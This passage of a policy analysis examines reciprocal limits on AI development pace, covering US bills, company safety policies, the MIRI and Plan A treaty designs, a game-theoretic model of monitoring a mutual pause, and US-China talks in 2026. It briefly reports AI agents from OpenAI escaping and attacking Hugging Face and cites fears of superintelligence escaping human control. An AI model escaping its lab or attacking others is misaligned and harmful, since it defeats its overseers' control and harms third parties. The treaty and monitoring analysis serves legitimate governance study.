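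The objection is stronger against this bill than against most limits on pace, because creating a cabinet department and writing its first rules could easily take more than a year. By Gan's equations, American developers could lose their entire lead in that time, even with tighter export controls, unless the lead is larger than the public rankings suggest. Sanders thinks superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify stopping, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

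An earlier bill, which Sanders proposed in March, would impose a moratorium on new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This moratorium would also apply regardless of what other countries do. However, according to its sponsors' announcement, the bill would prohibit exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. A country that refused to adopt such protections would lose access to those American exports, but American developers would still be subject to the moratorium.

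### Conditions in company policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, explains the change as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

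The policy ties Anthropic's restraint to its competitors in three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
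- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own work if necessary.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

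None of these covers a close race against careless competitors, which is when people most fear an accident. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Its six-week delay this autumn shows that it sometimes does pause. But competitors and governments can't rely on this freedom as they could on a promise to pause.

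In the policy, Anthropic also promises some protections regardless of what its competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, lists safeguards against chemical and biological weapons among them. This roughly matches the common view that a country can adopt safety minimums alone, while limits on its pace depend on rivals.

The change is partly one of emphasis. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee recalls that earlier versions also let the company drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic may go further in a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to publish by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

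OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, allows the company to lower its safety requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make a sudden collapse of standards less likely, but several developers with the same clause could still lower their standards step by step, each staying slightly more protective than the developer it was responding to.

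### If each side waits for the other

If the American limit starts only once China has one in force, and the Chinese limit starts only once America has one in force, neither ever starts. Legislators can avoid this by having both limits start on the same day, once both countries have passed their laws. Treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect in 2005, after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough developed countries to account for 55% of all developed countries' 1990 emissions.

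A shared starting date doesn't help if an important country refuses to take part. If a limit takes effect only once particular rivals have joined, each of them can veto it. For example, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can enter into force only when 44 listed countries have ratified it. The United States and China signed but did not ratify it, and the treaty has never taken effect.

Trial and two-step limits reduce this problem because someone moves first. Others would drop the condition entirely. Casar argues that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to accept. That is a good argument against leaving decisions to companies, but it doesn't answer the concern about foreign rivals.

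### If the certifier is biased

Whoever decides whether a rival has complied can start or stop a national limit, so every interested party will try to influence the decision. A president who wants to race could declare on weak evidence that China has fallen short, and one who has just signed an agreement could overlook real violations. In the milder EU case, governments that disliked the 30% target also had a say in whether other countries had done enough to trigger it.

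Companies might also capture the certifier. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a reader imagines that AI companies form a self-regulation group and win it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The group then blocks everyone else's research and continues its own in the name of safety.

Scholefield and colleagues would give the most sensitive tests to public institutes and leave audits of security and management to accredited private firms. But a national institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country. The United States would then have to accept Chinese testers' findings about Chinese models, and vice versa. As of early 2025, China had no official safety institute, although researchers had identified five institutions that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international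 body might carry out inspections, which would reduce suspicion but require both countries to admit foreign inspectors.

Independent reviewers can help even when the developer controls the evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn that important evidence is missing, though they can't judge it themselves. A rival government would probably want more assurance than that before slowing its own AI development.

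### If nobody agrees that the threshold has been crossed

A treaty whose limits take effect only when AI becomes dangerous requires the parties to recognize the danger in time, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this will be hard. Its policy defines "highly capable" models using a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to apply.

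Several assessments appeared within a week in November. METR thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for doubling the pace, though it called this uncertain. The next day, the paper says, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

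Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. If a treaty did not specify which one counts, its members would be left arguing over whether to pause. Anthropic also had full access to its own models and staff, while rival governments would not have full access to each other's.

Anthropic's declaration probably does not oblige it to delay anything. The commitment for a clear leader applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and such evidence is unlikely while the American frontier companies are so close together.

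Tests can't settle such disputes yet. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI safety institute, which does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who has pointed out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill probably lacks the skill, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. The result that should trigger a pause is therefore the one most open to dispute. Righetti proposes tests that would convince skeptics, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. However, the model may improve before such a trial finishes.

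Governments could instead use a trigger that is easy to measure. Compute is the usual choice, but proposed thresholds for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Some researchers propose that governments revise the threshold every couple of months, but that would mean repeatedly renegotiating the most important term of the agreement.

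Another reply, from the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they continue, as other high-risk industries must. Disagreement would then delay development instead of allowing it to proceed. The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues allows for this, since its institutes must be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable. But the treaty would then restrict development whenever safety was uncertain, not only when danger was clear, and a government that signed expecting few restrictions might have to pause much sooner than it had planned.

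## Treaties for a mutual pause and the conditions under which they hold

A treaty that restricts AI from its first day avoids arguments over whether models have crossed a danger threshold. But two rivals would still have to keep to a slowdown for years while each has a reason to cheat. There are two detailed designs for such a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. MIRI's treaty would stop AI progress for as long as safety requires, possibly for decades. Plan A would let AI advance slowly until about 2035, stop it for five years, and then let it resume.

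### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep training models that predate the treaty, but with no more than 10^23 further operations.

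These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and the American state laws apply only above 10^26. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could exempt larger projects it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

A cap on compute would not stop progress by itself, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after four years, a model trained at the cap would match one that takes 81 times as much compute today. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

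The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where each has a veto, and could add other members later. MIRI wants every country to join. Countries in the treaty could buy AI chips and use them under inspection, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside it.

A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council can then demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, and can call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "protective actions" against a project, including cyberattacks and military strikes on its hardware. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

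The council acts only by consensus, so either of its two founders, China and the United States, could veto an inspection of its own sites. Enforcement between them would depend on what each learned through its own intelligence services and was willing to do about it.

The treaty has no end date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but during that year it must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. MIRI suggests possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of success over years. Experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse.

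### Plan A

Plan A is a story about how things could go well. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments step in. The US government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that pays, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer, Scott Alexander, contributed to the plan. The deal has four stages:

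1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centers that both can audit.
2. From the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.
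3. In 2035 both countries stop at models that match the best human experts. They keep these models in guarded data centers and use them for alignment research.
4. In 2040, once they trust the results, they restart.

Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the point was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The two designs differ most on how capable AI should become before everyone stops. MIRI would stop below the level of some 2025 models, because once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control what people do with it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive inspections. Plan A accepts that risk to get help with alignment from very capable models, and relies on keeping them contained.

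Other countries would join Plan A as observers with little say. In return they would get data centers, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Plan A aims for a "trustless" deal, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains as one where neither side can defect even if it wants to. Alexander lists no penalties for a breach, but if one side threw out the auditors, the other's obvious response would be to resume development.

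The shared ceiling could cause repeated disputes because both countries have to keep agreeing on how fast to raise it, and the country that is behind will often want a different speed from the one that is ahead.

### How a treaty should end

Proposals for a pause usually describe the limits in much more detail than how to lift them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified an achievement that would end the agreement. The treaties mostly provide for a country that wants to leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023.

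Finke assumes a cap on training compute and grades six conditions for raising it:

| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
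| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety and preparedness tracks the risk best, but nobody can yet say how much would be enough. Finke therefore suggests a five-year treaty to give governments time to decide. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A deadlock would probably end the restrictions eventually under Finke's plan, but would keep them in place under MIRI's consensus rule.

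Finke would let a country withdraw at four months' notice, a third of the period MIRI proposes. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center is four months, so if a country outside the treaty started building one, the members could withdraw before it was ready. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

If one country announces that it is withdrawing from the treaty, the other can restart development at the same moment. Secret development is more dangerous because it gives the cheater a head start.

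### When both countries would keep the agreement

Gan tests whether two self-interested countries would sign a pause and then keep it. In the model, if a country secretly advances, its rival discovers this at random, on average *m* times a month, and each country pays *η* for every unit of *m* to maintain this verification. If the rival finds out within its response window of *w* months, it restarts and both countries race; otherwise it loses its position and the cheater takes everything.

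Let *C* be a country's payoff when both pause, *R* its payoff when both race and *T* its payoff from cheating successfully. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so a country has no reason to cheat if

*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* + e^(−*mw*) × *T*

This rearranges to *m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) measures how tempting it is to cheat. Each country must also prefer the monitored pause to a race, so *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/*η*. The two countries may differ in all of these quantities, and both have to pass both tests. An agreement can therefore hold only if

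the larger *ξ*/*w* ≤ the smaller (*C* − *R*)/*η*

For a mutual pause to hold, monitoring strong enough to deter the harder-to-deter country must cost no more than the country with less to gain is willing to pay.

In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. That makes *ξ* equal to ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. Gan sets *η* at 27, so a monitored pause is at least as good as a race up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The rate needed for deterrence is below that limit, so the agreement passes. At the lowest rate that deters cheating, each country's payoff, net of monitoring, is 1.64.

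At a detection rate of 0.032 a month, a secret program would run for 31 months on average before anyone noticed, and the chance of discovering it within the window would be only 32%. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. But a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which many governments would find unacceptable. The most monitoring that both countries would accept raises the chance of discovery only to 49%. A 90% chance would require a detection rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times the rate that monitoring would achieve.

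Passing the test does not guarantee cooperation, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to advance. The threat to restart also has to be credible, meaning that a country that discovers cheating would rather race than let the cheater win.

In Gan's simulations, reciprocity helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A 12-month pause with extra safety research leaves a 29% risk of global catastrophe if the leader pauses alone and 27% if both countries pause, so the rival's participation adds little. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger for both. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

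### Why the agreement weakens with time

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A country that starts to cheat in the second year has more compute than it would have had in the first. Because its target hasn't moved, it catches up faster. The other country then has less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring.

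| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating (a race pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two sides of the condition become equal in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but its burden on the countries would outweigh what they gain from the pause. The visible gap between their models is the same in month 24 as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger from the shrinking window.

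Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, and the date moves a long way when they change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
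| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36. A country that started cheating after that would not catch up before the scheduled restart.

The treaty would commit the follower to match the leader's safety research, which Gan estimates would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the same cut lowers the catastrophe risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation more valuable, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and will pay for more monitoring. The commitment is worth including as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the price of monitoring.

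The last row of the table suggests that a treaty between the United States and China would be hard to sustain, because Gan's follower does research at only 13% of the leader's speed, while a China with a tenth of America's compute would reach about 32%. In Gan's results, the agreement lasts until month 8.0 with a follower at 27% and month 2.5 with one at 42%, so a treaty with China would last until some point between the two. If chip exports cut the American advantage to twofold, the agreement could not start at all unless monitoring became cheaper. Export controls may therefore make a treaty easier to keep, even though they look like an alternative to one.

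The result also depends on the level of danger. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. With the 80% from Gan's own simulations, the threat to restart is not credible at first, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of Gan's usual 75%, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. The main example falls between these two cases and is therefore favorable to cooperation.

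Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. Yet in the simulations, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the shrinking window is less important.

### Growing compute in the two designs

Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the agreement holds in Gan's example, and compute grows enormously throughout. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, calls this compute "dry tinder" because both countries could quickly redirect it to building superintelligence if the deal collapsed. The plan's designers are open to a version that restricts compute more and algorithms less, which they concede would be easier to enforce.

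MIRI's draft deals with the problem more directly, since the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year and the research ban would keep chips from improving. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a real freeze on chips would keep the window from shrinking. The freeze would also deprive the economy of computing power that Plan A relies on to pay for everything else.

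### Secret projects

Gan's cheater uses its whole national program, but under either treaty most of a country's chips would be in data centers open to foreign inspectors. A secret project could use only chips that the inspectors never found. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

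As a rough check, Gan's assumptions imply that 1.5% of the compute gives about 12% of the speed, since a quarter of the compute gives half. In the simpler version of the model, where research doesn't accelerate and the follower starts six months behind, this lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 26. The window would not shrink either, because every new chip would go to a monitored site. The 26 months doesn't contradict the project's figure of a decade, because catching up with the frontier is easier than gaining a decisive advantage. But it is much shorter than a five-year pause, so Plan A still needs a good chance of discovering a secret project after it has begun.

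A breakthrough in algorithms could make hidden chips far more dangerous. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if researchers can still publish freely, someone will probably find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wants governments to restrict who can learn about advanced methods. The project's side replies that Plan A is already meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

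Another commenter argues that even if secrecy kept such an algorithm to Washington and Beijing, each could run it without the other's knowledge. The treaty would then survive only if both governments were too afraid of losing control to use it.

MIRI would instead prevent the discovery by banning the research. Scher and colleagues think a ban is feasible because probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and only about 5,000 do technical work at leading companies. They admit that a few researchers pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

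### States outside the deal

A pause by the United States and China also gives every other country time to catch up. MIRI estimates that the next closest developer would need a couple of years, so its treaty aims at worldwide membership. It would offer reluctant states access to chips and security guarantees, then impose sanctions, and finally use force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent, since India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and acquired nuclear weapons. MIRI acknowledges this but replies that a treaty on superintelligence cannot allow such exceptions. Its draft therefore permits strikes on outsiders, but a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war as destructive as the accident it was meant to prevent.

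Alexander thinks that no other country could do much with AI alone, so Plan A relies on rewards. That seems reasonable for the first years, when the two leaders and their allies control nearly all chip production, but less so after a decade of better chips and algorithms. Finke addresses this with the short notice period, which lets members protect their lead over outsiders by ending the pause.

### A pause that never ends

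Opponents of a pause worry that governments would never lift it. MIRI accepts that the halt it proposes could last for decades. It argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that a treaty designed for a long halt can still end early if leaders become confident sooner, while a short one might expire before the problem is solved. But lifting the restrictions would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either government could keep them in place if it preferred the status quo, regardless of the scientific evidence.

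Plan A includes a restart partly because its designers think a very long pause would fail. Alexander gives four reasons:

- Treaties between rivals tend to break down within a few decades.
- A secret project gets more dangerous the longer it runs.
- Better chips and algorithms will eventually put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory, and then no inspector could find every project.
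- Delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that the race might resume after a collapse in worse political conditions than before. The project's members are uncertain about this. Their scenario includes a much longer halt, "Plan S", as an alternative, and one member writes that it might even be better than Plan A.

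Gan's results give more reason to fear an early collapse than a permanent pause, at least when countries stay only because it benefits them. A collapse is more dangerous if it comes as a surprise, with one country already ahead. Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart or requiring faster detection as the pause goes on. Finke's plan could accommodate both if the members reviewed the treaty every year instead of waiting until the fifth year.

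## Bargaining between the United States and China over slowing AI

Neither the United States nor China wanted a treaty to slow AI in 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They set up ways to exchange information about AI risks and, by American accounts, agreed on a few principles, but neither accepted a limit on the pace of AI development. Anyone who hopes for reciprocal limits has to explain what would lead both governments to accept them.

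### The diplomatic record of 2026

The Beijing summit led to a new US–China trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States in September. Including AI in trade negotiations lets negotiators exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a dispute over another issue can also end the AI talks. In July 2024, for example, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

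In mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib recount in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea because of competition with China. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering".

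Xi arrived in Washington the following week. Before their talks on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi was more cautious in public and stressed that AI must develop under human control. The two presidents agreed to continue the AI dialogue, open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

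A few days later Trump signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, officially called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after Trump's preferred name for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Trump did not wait for a Chinese equivalent, so he treated safety practices as something the United States could adopt alone, but he refused limits on pace because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

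The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip export rules. Trump then told NBC that both sides favored "minimum guardrails". The next day Bessent announced an agreement on AI in the military. The presidents expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the two governments have agreed

| Measure | Kind | What remains open |
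|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Information-sharing | What each side has to disclose |
| Incident channel | Information-sharing | Which incidents count, who answers, and what happens next |
| Exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expected from the November talks | Information-sharing that could lead to shared safety minimums | Whether either government will require the tests |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | A minimum rule for armed forces, not for developers | What counts as major, and how to check |
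| "Minimum guardrails" | A safety minimum in name | All of the content |

None of these measures limits the pace of AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow it.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes short statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council, which used almost the same words to announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to "AI". This difference matters little in a dialogue, but the two governments would have to settle it in a treaty. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a limit on those would restrict much less than a limit on AI in general.

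If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning through the incident channel could prevent that. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

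In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. But even a well-designed communication channel works only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The military agreement is broader than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent describes the new rule as covering every major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither this rule nor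 the minimum guardrails. It quotes only Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

The military agreement probably does involve competition, although Bessent said otherwise. An army that waits for human approval may react more slowly than one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to care whether the other complies. Neither can easily tell from outside whether a person made a decision. A limit on the pace of AI development has the same problem, although the military agreement does nothing to slow development.

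Trump admitted that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" means. In a speech the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The guardrails might eventually become common testing requirements, but for now they don't oblige either government to do anything.

### The Chinese case against slowing down

Beijing's main objection is that a slowdown would preserve American dominance. Singer attributes the foreign ministry's response partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economic development. From Beijing's perspective, the calls to slow down came from companies that are ahead, and Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China needs to catch up.

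China raised a similar objection to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which it denounced as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb a year later. In 1996, after 45 tests, it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests. China may therefore accept a limit on AI once it has caught up, but by then the United States would have lost its lead.

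Whether a slowdown would keep China in second place depends on what kind of limit the two countries adopt. If both had to wait 90 days before using each new model for research, the gap would stay roughly the same. A shared ceiling on capabilities would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. China should therefore prefer a ceiling, while the United States should prefer equal limits on pace. If the United States offered a ceiling, it would be making a concession, and the objection that a slowdown preserves American dominance would be much weaker.

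Chinese officials are open to some international rules. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says China is willing to keep talking with the United States and wants the United Nations to play a central role in AI governance. A central UN role would give other developing countries a say and make it harder for Washington to set the terms. Working through the UN would also take time, and a country that wants to use its lead for a slowdown has to act before the lead disappears.

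### Threats and equal terms

Goldstein and Salib assume that China will refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that slows both countries. Throttling means holding a rival back by restricting something it needs. For AI, the obvious candidate is compute, which Washington can restrict by limiting chip exports and remote access to data centers.

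The proposal combines a threat, which makes the absence of a deal worse for China, with mutual terms, which make the deal itself better. Gan's game, with survival worth 1 and strategic control worth 4, shows how the two interact. Suppose that a country would get a share *σ* of control under a mutual pause and expects a share *ρ* from a race. If we ignore development costs and keep Gan's 10% chance of catastrophe during a pause, the country prefers the pause when

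0.9 × (1 + 4*σ*) ≥ (1 − *p*₂) × (1 + 4*ρ*)

where *p*₂ is again the chance of catastrophe in a race. The table, which is not in Gan's paper, gives the smallest share of control that each country would accept. In the second column, both expect half of the control from a race. In the last two, American throttling has cut China's expected share to 30%.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Either country, without throttling | China, with throttling | United States, with throttling |
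|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 20% | 42% | 24% | 59% |
| 40% | 25% | 12% | 38% |

In the first row, racing is no more dangerous than pausing, so each country insists on at least the share it expects from the race, which is Goldstein and Salib's point about second place. Throttling makes China willing to accept less, as they intend, but it also makes the United States demand more. At a 20% risk, a self-interested United States that could hold China to 30% would rather carry out the threat and race than accept an even split. It would accept an even split only if it put the risk of a race at about 29% or higher.

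Throttling can help the United States get better terms, but it does not increase what the two countries gain from a deal. That gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe, and both have to believe the danger is real. Throttling also makes an American promise of equal terms less believable, since China would wonder why the United States was offering half when it could get more. The United States could address this doubt by committing to equal terms in a treaty before adding restrictions. Throttling may also hurt the United States enough to make an even split attractive again.

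China can also restrict exports that the United States needs. On 29 September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. By mid-November both governments had suspended these measures for a year. American pressure got China to respond, but the result was a truce in which neither side made a concession on AI. Supplies of rare earths were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

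### Whether to keep chip controls or trade them away

Amodei and Bessent would keep the controls whether or not China agrees to anything. Amodei argues that they protect the lead that makes a domestic slowdown feasible. Bessent argues that a lead for American labs is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. On this view, trading the controls for a promise from China would be a mistake.

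Others would offer to relax the controls in return for cooperation on safety. The best argument for this is that pressure loses its effect if the target can't end it by complying. In AsiaOne's report of his remarks after Shenzhen, Bessent described firm restrictions on chips and remote access but named nothing China could do to have them lifted. The controls give Beijing no reason to slow down if it expects them to continue whatever it does.

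Relaxing the controls might also be worth less to China than it seems. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a license is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said they had ordered few because China is trying to build its own chip industry, and that this industry is probably many years behind. If so, Beijing is giving up compute now to depend less on the United States later. Threatening to stop selling H200s or offering to sell more would then have little effect. Washington would have more leverage bargaining over better chips, access to foreign data centers or chipmaking machines. But each new restriction also gives China another reason to become self-sufficient, which will weaken later threats.

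Selling China a large number of advanced chips in exchange for an agreement could also undermine that agreement, since in Gan's model a pause is harder to sustain when the two countries have similar amounts of compute. The United States could reduce this problem by selling chips only for data centers that both countries can inspect, as Plan A proposes. China would get more computing power for its economy, and inspectors would know where the chips were. The United States could also offer something unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs, which would not help China cheat.

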